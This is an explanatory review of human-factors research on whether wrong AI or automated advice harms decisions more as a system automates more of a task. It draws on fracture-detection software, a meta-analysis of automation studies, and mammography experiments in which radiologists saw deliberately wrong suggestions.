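# Does wrong machine-learning advice do more harm when more of the decision is automated?

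## The human-factors claim and what a test of it must measure

Fracture-detection software is a typical machine-learning decision aid. Developers train a program on many X-rays to score new images for signs of a broken bone. The doctor or nurse treating the patient looks at both the image and the program's result before making a diagnosis. Emergency departments in England perform 2.1 million X-rays a year, and staff miss a fracture on an estimated 3.7% to 8.7% of them, according to *Systematic assessment of the medical utility of radiology and diagnostic Artificial Intelligence*, the protocol for a trial of such software. NICE, which assesses health technologies for the National Health Service, puts missed or late diagnoses at 3% to 10% and notes that a specialist's definitive report can take days or weeks to arrive.

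The software is usually right. In *The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography*, Gurabi, Hosseini-Begtary and colleagues (2026) tested one product on two batches of emergency X-rays from a single centre. It was correct on 90.7% of cases from November 2023 and 94.1% from February 2024. In the February batch it was wrong on 68 of 1,143 cases, and apart from a "Doubt" category for middling scores, nothing in the output distinguished these from the 1,075 correct results.

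Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have a general claim about what happens in cases like those 68. In a 2021 talk for NASA, *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, the psychologist Christopher Wickens said that automation helps when it is correct and hurts when it fails, and that both effects grow as it takes over more of the task. Researchers call this the routine-failure trade-off, or the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher the tree, the harder it falls. If the claim holds for X-rays, correct advice will help clinicians more when the software recommends a treatment than when it circles a suspicious spot, and wrong advice will harm their decisions more.

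Wickens attributes the larger drop in performance when a more automated system fails to what people stop doing. Someone who relies on a good system looks at the raw information less often, and so may not notice when something goes wrong. People also remember less about a situation when they have made no choices in it, which psychologists call the generation effect, and their manual skill can fade over a long period. The damage should be worst at the first failure, because people don't expect it.

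### Stages, levels and degree

Testing the claim requires a definition of "more of the task". The usual one comes from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which describes four stages that can be automated: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying the action out. In a hospital, a monitor that picks out abnormal vital signs automates the gathering. A program that combines those signs into a diagnosis automates the analysis, one that recommends a drug automates the choice, and an infusion pump that delivers the drug automates the last stage.

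A system's level is how much of the work it does within a stage. Wickens illustrates this with a collision-avoidance aid for pilots. At the assessment stage, a low-level aid displays all nearby aircraft, while a high-level aid displays only the one most likely to be a threat. At the decision stage, a low-level aid offers possible courses of action ("climb or turn left"), while a high-level aid issues a single command and sometimes executes it.

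Stage and level together determine the degree of automation. Other things being equal, the degree is higher when a system automates a later stage, has a higher level of automation within a stage, or both. These rules only rank systems, so they can't establish that one system is twice as automated as another or that two steps up the scale are the same size.

Some pairs of systems cannot be ranked by degree of automation. One example is the display that shows only the most threatening aircraft and the aid that lists "climb" and "turn left". The aid automates a later stage, but at a low level, since the pilot still has to pick. The display automates an earlier stage, but almost completely. The rules do not specify how to weigh a difference in level against a difference in stage, so neither system has the higher degree. The same is true of software that makes a diagnosis on its own and software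 that lists every accepted treatment for a diagnosis the doctor has already made. An experiment comparing such a pair might help a hospital choose between them, but it could not provide evidence for or against the trade-off.

### Where machine-learning outputs fall on the scale

A highlighted region automates the least of the decision, because the person receives only a location. A box drawn on a mammogram, for example, directs the radiologist's attention to a place without identifying what is there. The program must have done some analysis to pick that place, so the output falls between gathering information and analysing it. The American billing codes for medical services make a similar distinction. According to *Developing current procedural terminology codes that describe the work performed by machines*, they classify software as assistive, augmentative or autonomous, and an assistive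 service detects relevant data but does not analyse or interpret it.

A probability, such as an 87% chance of a fracture, belongs to the analysis stage. A diagnostic label belongs there too, but at a higher level of automation, because someone has already chosen the cutoff for a positive result. The product that Gurabi and colleagues tested shows "Positive" for a score of 90% or more and "Negative" for a score below 50%. It shows "Doubt" for everything in between, so a clinician who sees only the label cannot tell a score of 51% from one of 89%.

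A recommended action, such as a choice of breast-cancer therapy for a particular patient, belongs to the next stage. An automatic decision is the highest level of that stage, and it reaches the final stage if the system also acts on it. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right*, a legal analysis of automated medical decisions, describes intermediate systems that are partly automated, making the decision themselves and asking for human input only in certain instances. Reading an image with no clinician involved is analysis at its highest level. McNamara, Yi and Lotter (2024), in *The clinician-AI interface*, place it at the far end of the possible roles for imaging AI. It becomes an automatic decision once a clinic sends patients home because of the result.

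A diagnosis counts as analysis here, even though doctors speak of "deciding" on one. Wickens separates "what's going on" from "what do we do?", and a label such as "wrist fracture" answers only the first question, because the clinician still has to choose among several surgical and non-surgical treatments. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) draws the same line, giving an aid that diagnoses a lower degree of automation than one that also advises what to do about the diagnosis. The classification depends on how the task is described. For a radiologist whose whole job is to report "fracture" or "no fracture", the label is the final product and could reasonably be called the decision. If the task is the care of the patient, the label remains analysis, and that is the more useful convention here because it allows comparisons across specialties.

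Each category of BI-RADS, the standard scale on which radiologists rate breast images, describes how suspicious the image looks, which is analysis, and also carries a next step in care. Category 2 means a benign finding and a return to routine screening, while category 4 means a suspicious finding and, ordinarily, a biopsy. A suggestion of category 4 therefore gives anyone who knows the scale both a reading of the image and a recommendation. The experiments in which radiologists rated mammograms beside deliberately wrong BI-RADS suggestions are hard to use as evidence for any claim about stages, because each suggestion combined analysis with a recommendation.

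Regulators face the same difficulty. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that European device law uses the manufacturer's stated purpose to distinguish software that informs a clinical decision from software that drives one, but that the software's actual influence depends on how people use it. The boundary matters a good deal for the trade-off because a 2014 meta-analysis of conventional automation found that most of the harm arose at the step from analysing information to choosing an action.

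### What counts as a failure

Researchers have used "automation failure" for several different events. *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) argues that the lack of a clear account has caused confusion about which failures are fit to test the predictions. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, replies to critics who had worked with a computerised procedure system for nuclear control rooms. It names three events that would qualify. The system might suddenly be unavailable, fail to inform the operator of a critical state, or suggest wrong steps.

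When an aid stops working, the person usually knows it and has to return to manual work. The harm then comes from rusty skills and a poor grasp of the current situation. When an aid fails to flag something it should, such as a tumour, nothing on the screen prompts a check. A reader who takes the missing flag for an all-clear commits an error of omission. When an aid gives wrong advice, it presents the person with specific false information, and following it is an error of commission. Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion instead of checking for oneself, produces both kinds of error, according to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010).

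The same mistake by a machine-learning classifier can appear as silence or as wrong advice, depending on the display. A program that only draws boxes marks nothing when it classifies an image as normal, whereas the fracture software prints "Negative". Readers may well respond differently to a missed fracture in the two displays.

A more basic reason to distinguish a stopped aid from a wrong one is that a stopped aid leaves people with whatever unaided ability they still have, while a wrong one can push them below it. The explanations for why failures do more harm under heavier automation also don't automatically carry over to wrong advice. The "out of the loop" account suits pilots and plant operators, but it applies less to a radiologist reading a single X-ray, who has the raw data on the screen and no moving process to lose track of. And a program that errs on 6% of cases produces scattered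 errors, many of which the radiologist may never learn about, rather than one shocking first failure.

Wickens and colleagues reasonably insist that the failure must be in the aid itself. In the nuclear experiment, a relief valve failed to close while the procedure system, so far as they could tell, kept working. A highly automated aid might be expected to help in that situation. They also object that the experiment did not measure routine performance, so half of the trade-off went untested.

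### Gain and fall

For wrong advice on single cases, two quantities capture the claim:

Gain = accuracy with correct advice − unaided accuracy on those same cases

Fall = unaided accuracy on the wrong-advice cases − accuracy with wrong advice on those same cases

The trade-off holds between two aids if the more automated one has both the larger gain and the larger fall. More automation is better if only the gain is larger, and worse if only the fall is larger.

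A study with one degree of automation can therefore show that wrong advice does harm, but not that the harm increases with the degree. Most research on AI advice has this limit. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets, with over 41,000 judgments on tasks from skin-cancer diagnosis to spotting deepfakes. The differences it reports imply that advice raised accuracy by about 5.5 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 5.3 when the AI was wrong. Because the AI was right 77% of the time, the net gain was roughly three points. This is good evidence that wrong advice does harm, but it doesn't show whether the harm increases with the degree of automation. Some of the datasets gave the advice as a bare choice and others as a probability, but the tasks and the people changed along with the format.

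Accuracy also does not always fall when the advice is wrong. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed online participants a language model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, on questions where the model had low confidence. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, the latter a change too small to distinguish from zero. The second answer may sometimes have been correct, or choosing between two answers may have kept people thinking. The study had no matching condition that showed a single answer, so its results don't establish whether the lower level of automation protected participants.

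Both formulas include an unaided baseline because the cases a program gets wrong are often hard for people too. Without it, the whole difference in accuracy between right-advice and wrong-advice cases could be mistaken for an effect of the advice. Pharmer and colleagues deliberately built this overlap in difficulty into a simulated ship-steering task, in which their aid erred on 41% of the hard problems, 27% of the moderate ones and none of the easy ones. The data from Berger and colleagues suggest the same overlap. When one unaided person disagreed with the AI and the AI was right, a second unaided person gave the right answer 71% of the time. When the first person was right and the AI was wrong, the second person gave the right answer only 47% of the time.

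The pattern does not always hold. In *Comparing Radiologists' and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms*, a 2026 pilot with 30 cases, the AI did poorly on seven cases and most radiologists answered wrongly on six, but only one case was in both groups. Researchers therefore have to measure difficulty in each study rather than apply a standard correction.

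Rates of agreement with the AI cannot replace a baseline of how readers perform without it. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study* (2026), readers went along with 70% of the AI's misses and 76% of its false alarms. Some of them would have made the same errors alone, so only the remaining errors can be attributed to the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) makes the general point that agreement does not show reliance when a person's own first answer matches the advice.

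How a study measures its unaided baseline can change the result. Many experiments ask for an answer, show the advice, then ask again. People who have already committed to an answer are slow to change it. In the pooled data of Berger and colleagues, they adopted correct advice that contradicted them only 34% of the time, and kept a correct answer against wrong advice 80% of the time. When an aid shows its output from the start, people have no earlier answer to hold on to, so wrong advice could reduce their accuracy more. Studies can avoid this problem by using a separate unaided group, which requires more participants, or by testing the same readers with and without the aid weeks apart, which takes more time.

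Experimenters can plant wrong outputs, called seeded errors, to get enough wrong-advice cases to analyse. A real program might err on only 6% of cases. Seeding also lets experimenters show the same image to some readers with correct advice and to others with incorrect advice, so that differences in difficulty between images don't affect the comparison. However, seeded errors are less realistic. They may occur in easy cases that no real program would get wrong, and readers may catch them more readily than natural errors.

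### A worked example

The numbers here are invented. Suppose that two aids automate different amounts of the decision but err on exactly the same cases, and that people working alone find those cases slightly harder than the rest.

| | Accuracy where the aid is right | Accuracy where the aid is wrong | Gain | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 75% | 70% | | |
| Low-degree aid | 80% | 60% | 5 points | 10 points |
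| High-degree aid | 90% | 30% | 15 points | 40 points |

Both gain and fall grow with the degree of automation, so the trade-off holds. The table also shows that the naive comparison would overstate the harm from wrong advice. With the high-degree aid, accuracy is 60 points lower in wrong-advice cases than in right-advice cases, but only 40 of those points are harm from wrong advice. Another 15 are the gain from right advice, and the remaining 5 are due to the difference in difficulty between the cases.

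Which aid is better overall depends on how often they err. If *e* is the share of cases on which the aids are wrong, overall accuracy is:

Low-degree aid: 80% × (1 − *e*) + 60% × *e* = 80% − 20% × *e*

High-degree aid: 90% × (1 − *e*) + 30% × *e* = 90% − 60% × *e*

The two are equal when 10% = 40% × *e*, so *e* is 25%. When the advice is wrong in 10% of cases, people score 84% with the high-degree aid and 78% with the low-degree aid. At 25%, they score 75% with either. At 40%, they score 66% with the high-degree aid and 72% with the low-degree aid, both below the 73% they score unaided. In general, the break-even error rate is the extra gain divided by the sum of the extra gain and the extra fall, here 10 / (10 + 30).

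The more automated aid can therefore be the better one to install even if the trade-off is real. In the example, a fall four times as large did not matter much at an error rate of 10%. But two of the example's assumptions favor the more automated aid. The first is that both aids err equally often. Real aids need not, and a system that recommends treatment can go wrong even after a correct diagnosis. The second is that all mistakes are equally harmful. If each mistake on a wrong-advice case did three times the damage of a mistake elsewhere, the break-even point would drop from 25% to 10 / (10 + 90), or 10%. A program wrong on 9.3% of cases, as the fracture software was in November 2023, would be only just below that point.

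## Evidence from conventional automation

Researchers began comparing different degrees of automation around 1990, mostly in simulated cockpits, control rooms and air traffic displays. Few of the aids were machine-learning systems, but the trade-off comes from this work. Wickens and three colleagues base their argument on a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 such studies. Three of the four wrote that meta-analysis with another researcher.

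### The 2014 meta-analysis

To qualify, a study had to compare at least two degrees of automation. Of the 18 studies, 14 used students, three used professionals such as pilots and air traffic controllers, and one used Air Force personnel who were new to the task. The team looked at performance while the automation worked, performance after it broke down, workload, and situation awareness, which is a person's grasp of what the system and its surroundings are doing.

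The original papers rarely reported effect sizes, so the team could not average them and used rankings instead. For each study, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation, with unaided work at the bottom, and again by how well people performed. Conditions whose performance did not differ significantly shared a rank. The team calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree. It is +1 if the more automated condition did better in every pair and −1 if it did worse in every pair.

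While the automation worked, performance generally rose with the degree of automation, with an average tau of +.51 across 16 studies. Nine studies also tested performance after a return to manual control, and their average tau was −.34. Performance fell with more automation in five of the nine, rose in one, and showed essentially no effect in three. The evidence that more automation harms performance after a failure is therefore thinner than the evidence that it helps during routine operation. It is also statistically weaker. The team used a one-tailed test, which looks only for an effect in the predicted direction, and got p = .03. A two-tailed test on the same figures gives about .06.

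The most striking results came from a smaller group of six studies, in which the less automated aid helped people assess the situation and the more automated one also helped them choose what to do. The average tau was +.68 for routine performance and −.90 for return to manual. The team concluded that people become much more vulnerable to failures once the automation takes over some or all of the choosing. They found no middle degree of automation that kept the benefits without the drawbacks, and advised designers who worry about failures to keep people at least partly involved in selecting and carrying out actions. If the same boundary exists for machine-learning aids, software that recommends a treatment is much riskier than software that offers a diagnosis.

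Tau measures how consistent an order is, not how large the differences are. A study scores +1 whether each step up in automation adds two points of accuracy or forty. The break-even calculation for choosing between two aids requires the actual sizes of the gain and fall, which the meta-analysis cannot provide.

Because the rankings include unaided work, tau also mixes comparisons between different aids with comparisons between aided and unaided work. The table gives tau for some possible results of a study that compares no aid, a low-degree aid and a high-degree aid.

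| Result | Kendall's tau, corrected for ties |
|---|---|
| The high-degree aid beats the low-degree aid, which beats no aid | +1 |
| Both aids beat no aid, and do not differ from each other | +.82 |
| The high-degree aid beats the other two conditions, which do not differ | +.82 |

The result in the second row scores +.82 even though the two aids performed alike, so it is no evidence that the degree of automation matters. Several studies in the meta-analysis have exactly this value. The method can also be wrong in the other direction, because a small experiment often misses a real difference and the meta-analysis then counts the conditions as tied.

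### What the −.90 rests on

Of the six studies that compared automated analysis with automated choice of action, one had military personnel schedule several drones, and three tested people with aids that were sometimes wrong. The other two, from 2011 and 2012, were by the same three researchers at the Technical University of Berlin, two of whom also wrote the meta-analysis. The 2011 study tested sleep-deprived people.

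Only the two Berlin studies appear among the nine with return-to-manual results. Their coefficients are −1 and −.82, which average −.91, and this matches the published −.90 apart from rounding. The figure therefore seems to rest on two studies from one laboratory. (The routine coefficients of the six studies average +.74, where the paper gives +.68, but nothing in the argument turns on that.)

Without the Berlin studies, the other seven return-to-manual coefficients average −.17, which is not significantly different from zero on the team's test (t = −1.2). A defender of the boundary between analysis and choice could fairly reply that the theory predicts this, because none of those seven studies crossed it. But on that reading, the sharpest claim in the meta-analysis depends on the two Berlin experiments, which may share peculiarities of task, training and participants, and the analysis includes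 no other group's data that bear on the claim.

A more basic problem with applying the −.34 and the −.90 to machine-learning aids is that neither figure includes cases of wrong advice. The team counted performance as return to manual only if the automation had broken down completely and people had to take over. When someone followed incorrect advice without noticing, the team treated the error as a sign of lost situation awareness.

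The situation-awareness results are weaker. Across 11 studies the average tau was −.29, with a one-tailed p-value just under .05. Five studies showed awareness falling with more automation, four showed no effect and two showed it rising. The measure combines very different things, from questionnaires about the state of the system to failures to notice an error. Even a strongly negative coefficient may reflect the difference between having an aid and having none. The 2012 Berlin study had a tau of −.71, the value that results from four conditions when people do best unaided and equally worse with each of three aids.

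None of the three studies with wrong advice is among those 11. The meta-analysis included their results from trials where the aid was right in the routine average, but left out the trials where it was wrong. In their later reply to critics, Wickens and colleagues describe the trade-off as covering automation that "fails or commits errors", but of these two cases, the meta-analysis measured performance only when automation failed.

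A hospital can therefore treat the −.90 as a warning about software outages, though the evidence is slim. The number does not apply when a doctor sees a false "Negative" on a screen that seems to be working normally. There, the experiments that the meta-analysis only partly used are better evidence than its averages.

### Three experiments with wrong advice

The earliest study is by Crocoll and Coury (1990), who had people identify aircraft using an imperfect aid that gave the aircraft's status, a recommendation, or both. The aids helped about equally when they were right, but when they were wrong, people who had received a recommendation did worse than people who had received only the status. The more automated aid therefore led to a larger drop in performance when it was wrong without a larger benefit when it was right, which is a worse result for automation than the trade-off predicts.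 The study's coefficient in the meta-analysis, +.71, is consistent with the aids helping about equally, since four conditions give that value when three aids tie and all beat having no aid.

*Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (Sarter and Schroeder, 2001) also compares status information with recommendations. In the study, 27 professional pilots flew 20 simulated approaches during which ice formed on the aircraft. Nine flew without an aid, nine had a status display that described the icing, and nine had a command display that gave instructions for responding to it. The experimenters also varied whether the aid was accurate, when the icing began, whether it was of a familiar kind, and whether the autopilot was on.

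Accurate information from either display helped pilots handle the ice better. With inaccurate information, they performed worse than pilots with no aid, and the drop was particularly large with the command display, the more automated of the two, and with unfamiliar icing. Accurate information probably helped more with the command display too, because the study scored +1 for routine performance in the meta-analysis, which is possible only if that display did better than the status display. The study is close to a full test of the trade-off for wrong advice because it has two degrees of automation, an unaided group, and aids that kept running while giving false information.

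With nine pilots in each group, one or two unusual people could shift the result noticeably. Wrong advice also probably did more harm here than it would in radiology, because the pilots had little time and few ways to check a display they doubted, whereas a radiologist can look at the image again. The aid simulated a "smart icing system", which Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002) describe in *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety*. Most icing sensors detect the ice itself, but the danger comes from the change in how the aircraft flies, which is hard for pilots to sense. The proposed system would estimate that change from flight data. Its developers explored neural networks for this purpose, so it resembled today's machine-learning aids.

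Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) tested whether the harm depends on how often the aid is right, which the pilot study could not address. They compared an aid that supplied information with three levels of aid that supported the decision itself, each at 60% and 80% reliability. At 80%, wrong output reduced accuracy more with all three decision aids than with the information aid. At 60%, wrong output reduced accuracy with both kinds of aid, and the information aid no longer had a clear advantage.

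This is probably because people rely on a decision aid once they have some trust in it, and they don't have much trust in one that is wrong in two cases out of five. Medical software is usually right more than 80% of the time, so the result at the higher reliability is more relevant. The three levels of decision aid did not differ from each other in the same way, which suggests that moving automation to a later stage mattered more than raising its level within that stage.

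A later experiment with the same task gives an idea of how large the effect is. Parasuraman, de Visser and colleagues (2012), in *Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias*, showed 100 young adults a map with three enemy units, several friendly units and a headquarters. Participants had ten seconds to pick the most dangerous enemy and the best artillery unit to engage it. The aid recommended a pairing, which participants could check by pressing a button to see the distances it was based on.

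Participants chose correctly on about 83% of trials without advice and about 94% with advice that was always right. When the advice was right on 80% of trials, their overall accuracy was about 89%, and they did clearly worse on the trials where it was wrong. If they did as well on the correct-advice trials in this block as they had when the advice was always right, their accuracy with wrong advice was about 69%. Correct advice would then have raised accuracy by about 11 points and wrong advice lowered it by about 15, so the aid would improve overall accuracy as long as it was wrong on fewer than about 42% of trials.

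That estimate is rough, because if accuracy with correct advice was two points higher than assumed, accuracy with wrong advice was eight points lower. Participants did the unaided trials first, so some of the apparent gain may come from practice. The 50 trials of perfect advice just before the imperfect block may also have made them too trusting. The study used one degree of automation, so it can't show whether accuracy would have fallen less with an information aid. Its main subject was a gene that regulates dopamine. Carriers of one combination of variants resisted wrong advice better than carriers of another, and the two groups did equally well with correct advice, so a smaller loss from wrong advice doesn't have to mean a smaller gain from correct advice.

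In all three comparisons of degree, wrong output did more harm as a recommendation than as information, at least when the aid was fairly reliable. These comparisons are better evidence for the trade-off in machine-learning aids than the −.90, but they are old and mostly small, and all used military or aviation tasks under time pressure. A later experiment in trauma care repeats the contrast with doctors and a medical aid.

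### The dispute over nuclear operators

Because this research relied heavily on students, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) challenged it in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* by testing the trade-off with licensed crews in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. The crews carried out realistic procedures by hand or with one of three increasingly automated versions of a computerised procedure system. More automation did not reduce workload or worsen the crews' handling of a failure. Their situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of what the trade-off predicts.

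Wickens and colleagues' two most basic objections were that a valve failed, not the aid, and that the study didn't measure routine performance. They also objected to how it measured situation awareness, which was by asking operators how important various plant readings were at a given moment. Operators may know that the state of a valve matters without knowing whether it is open or closed, and someone with a good general knowledge of the plant could answer well without following events. Wickens and colleagues also argued that the operators' own ratings supported the trade-off. The operators' reports of out-of-the-loop problems showed a trend in the predicted direction, but Jamieson and Skraaning discounted it because performance did not show it.

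The reply also questions whether eight crews in each ordering of the conditions were enough to detect a difference in failure performance. That is a reasonable doubt about the null results, but it does not explain the rise in situation awareness, which was large enough to show up in the same small sample. The reply's only argument against that rise is its objection to the measure. The objection is plausible, but it shows only that the crews' awareness of current values is unknown, not that it fell.

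Jamieson and Skraaning's broader case does not depend on the one experiment. In an earlier paper, *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they went back to the 18 studies in the meta-analysis and picked out the four whose participants were not students. In one, military personnel directing drones did worse in routine work as automation increased. A study of officers scheduling drones showed no effect, and neither did one of air traffic controllers, on any of the six measures. Routine performance improved with automation only in the icing study with pilots. They concluded that there was little evidence for the trade-off in complex work.

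The recount omits evidence against its conclusion. It takes its numbers from the meta-analysis, which gave the icing study a +1 for routine performance and left every other entry blank. The recount therefore misses the study's finding that wrong commands hurt professional pilots more than wrong status information did. That finding is the best evidence that the trade-off holds among experts, but the people defending the trade-off left it out when they coded the study for the meta-analysis.

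Wickens and colleagues concede that the meta-analysis had few real operators in realistic settings, and they say that how far the effect carries over to such settings is an open question. Jamieson and Skraaning concede that the meta-analysis supports useful predictions for simple work. They expect that removing the four studies that had no student participants would strengthen its results for laboratory tasks that people can learn in a few hours.

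How these findings apply to machine-learning aids depends largely on whether reading a medical image is simple or complex work in this sense. Like running a reactor control room, it takes years to learn, but judging a single still image is closer to the laboratory tasks. The nuclear result is a good reason not to assume that findings from students apply to specialists. It is weaker evidence about wrong advice, because the crews' aid never gave any.

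Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that degree of automation is a useful scale in practice. They cite a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration in which several airlines had written policies around fixed levels of automation and later abandoned them. Pilots could switch on the autopilot, flight director and automatic throttle in different combinations, which had no single order from least to most automated. Hospital software can have the same problem when one product marks a region, prints a label and suggests a next step, and users attend to different parts of the output. An experiment avoids this problem by fixing what each group sees, but its result may then apply to few real installations.

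### Missed aircraft conflicts and a withdrawn aid

A much larger experiment, again with students, has since tested the failure half of the trade-off. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) had 204 people keep aircraft from coming too close to each other in a simulated air traffic control task. Half used a lower-degree aid that coloured every pair of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and they judged for themselves whether the two would really conflict. The other half used a higher-degree aid that resolved conflicts by itself, by sending one aircraft 1,000 feet higher.

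Both aids handled 24 of the 30 conflicts correctly and missed the same six. The researchers call the response to these six a "return to manual", but the aid did not shut down. The display still showed it as active, and nothing indicated that it had missed a pair. The closest machine-learning equivalent is a detection program that leaves a tumour unmarked.

Participants with the higher-degree aid took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts that it missed, a little under half a standard deviation. The proportion that they resolved did not differ significantly between the groups. A delay of seconds matters when two aircraft are converging but generally not when someone is reading an X-ray, so a result that appeared only in response time may not carry over to X-ray reading.

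Two differences between the groups could have caused part of the delay. People with the lower-degree aid had to intervene in every conflict themselves, so they had far more practice at the action that a missed conflict required. They also raised more false alarms, intervening when two aircraft would have passed safely. People who intervene more readily tend to intervene sooner, even if they don't understand the traffic better. The experiment did not measure how well people detected conflicts while the aids were working, and it had no comparison group that did the same scenarios unaided, so it can't show how much either aid improved or worsened detection compared with working unaided.

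Griffiths and colleagues also tested the usual explanation for the trade-off, that automation leaves people with too little to do and too much trust in the system. Participants rated their workload and trust on a ten-point scale every three minutes. The group with the higher degree of automation did trust its aid more. But when a person's workload rose one point above their own average, their odds of catching a missed conflict fell by a factor of 1.75, and when their trust rose by a point, the odds improved by a factor of 1.36. Both results are the opposite of what the usual explanation implies. An earlier experiment from the same research programme found that rising trust slowed people down, so the cause of the delay remains unsettled even where the delay itself recurs.

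In *The Effects of Discontinuing Machine Learning Decision Support*, Bauer, Nofer and colleagues (2022) tested the complete withdrawal of a real machine-learning model. They had 291 online participants make a series of investment choices from four clues whose meaning they had to work out. About half also saw the predictions of a model that was right roughly 85% of the time. This group chose correctly 71.7% of the time, against 60.2% for the others. When the researchers removed the model without warning, the group that had used it scored 61.9%, and the group that had always worked alone scored 65.1%. The gap narrowed over the remaining rounds. People who saw the model make a mistake on their first decision overruled it more often and later did about as well as those who had never had it. The model had apparently kept people from learning a new skill, which is different from eroding a trained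 specialist's skill. The loss after withdrawal was 3.2 percentage points, much smaller than the earlier benefit of 11.5 points. Because the experiment compared a single aid with none, it doesn't show whether a model that supplied less of the answer would have done less damage.

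## Mammograms rated with deliberately wrong AI suggestions

In two experiments published in 2023, radiologists rated mammograms on the BI-RADS scale and could see a category supposedly chosen by an AI. The researchers had chosen the categories themselves and deliberately made some of them wrong. At least three people worked on both experiments, so the experiments are not fully independent.

Both teams counted a rating as correct only if it matched the reference category exactly. Category 3 means that a finding is probably benign and usually leads to another scan in about six months, while categories 4 and 5 both normally lead to a biopsy. Rating a 4 as a 5 mostly doesn't change what happens to the patient, but it counted as much as rating a 3 as a 4, which does. The percentages in these experiments are therefore a poor guide to how many patients wrong advice would harm.

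### Twelve wrong suggestions in forty

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each shown with a category suggested by a program. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the program, but wrong for 12 of the next 40. The program also displayed a heatmap, a coloured overlay marking the areas it had supposedly flagged as suspicious. Screenshots in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) show that the heatmap could be turned off.

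| Readers | Number | Average time reading mammograms | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 5 | 130 months | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

Each difference in the last column combines a gain from correct advice, a fall from wrong advice and any difference in difficulty between the two sets of cases. The fall can't be separated out because Dratsch and colleagues never had anyone rate the mammograms unaided, a limitation they acknowledge, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*.

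The figures for inexperienced readers fit many combinations of gain from right suggestions and loss from wrong ones. If these readers would have rated 65% of each set correctly on their own, the gain is about 15 points and the loss about 45. If they would have rated 70% of the mammograms with right suggestions correctly and 40% of the others, the gain is about 10 points and the loss about 20, and the other 30 points of the gap between the sets come from a difference in difficulty.

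In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) credits the experiment with strong internal validity, partly because it compared readers with themselves. This design rules out the possibility that the better readers happened to get the better advice, but the two sets of mammograms may still have differed in difficulty.

Wrong suggestions almost certainly did some harm. When the suggestion was wrong, the inexperienced readers were right no more often than someone picking one of the five categories at random, which would be 20% of the time. It is hard to believe that radiologists, even after only five months of mammography, would have done so badly alone. The experiment shows that wrong advice can mislead radiologists, but not how much it lowers their accuracy. Because every reader had the same aid, it also can't show whether the harm grows with the degree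 of automation.

Sánchez adds that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far above that of systems in clinical use and that the readings had no consequences for patients, so the results do not show how large the effect would be in routine screening. Seeing so many errors might have made the readers warier than they would be with a good product, as probably happened with the less reliable aids that Rovira and colleagues tested, but the run of ten right suggestions may have made them unusually trusting. Diagnostic Imaging reports that inexperienced readers gave the program's accuracy a median score of nine out of ten and their own ratings a two.

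### The same suggestion with more explanation

*The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations help radiologists catch wrong advice. The 92 radiologists, about two-thirds from Iran and the rest from Europe, did the task online on their own computers. Each rated the left and right breasts separately on 15 mammograms, making 30 ratings per person and 2,760 in all. The AI suggestion was wrong for eight of the 30 breasts, too high for four and too low for the other four. Six of the wrong suggestions were off by one category, and the other two were off by two.

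Radiologists rated 78% of breasts correctly when the suggestion was right and 28% when it was wrong. This 50-point difference also combines the gain from right suggestions, the drop from wrong ones and the difficulty of the breasts, since everyone saw the same wrong suggestions on the same breasts. The direction of the mistakes is better evidence that the advice caused some of them. When the suggestion was too low, 73% of the ratings were too low, and when it was too high, 58% were too high. If the breasts were just hard to rate, the errors would tend to go in both directions. The tenth mammogram was an exception, because the suggestion for one breast was too high but the radiologists' ratings on average did not follow it.

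Radiologists also made errors by rejecting correct advice. They were right 64% of the time, but would have been right 73% of the time if they had accepted every suggestion. When they departed from the suggestion, they were wrong in 70% of cases. Nearly half of all the ratings that were too high came from radiologists who had seen a correct suggestion and gone above it. Rejecting good advice can therefore remove much of an aid's possible benefit, and looking only at wrong-advice cases would hide this loss.

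The researchers randomly assigned some of the radiologists to three groups that received different amounts of explanation with the suggestion. The first group could see only the suggested category, and the second could also open a heatmap. The third had the heatmap and a chart of case attributes, such as the shape and margin of a mass and the patient's age, with bars showing how much each had supposedly influenced the result. A senior radiologist had drawn the heatmaps and scored the attributes by hand. Diagnostic errors did not differ significantly between the groups.

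This result does not bear directly on the routine-failure trade-off. The groups had different amounts of information about the suggestion, but the program proposed the same category to all of them. Comparing degrees of automation would have required a group that saw the heatmap but no category, so that the radiologists had to turn the marked area into a rating themselves.

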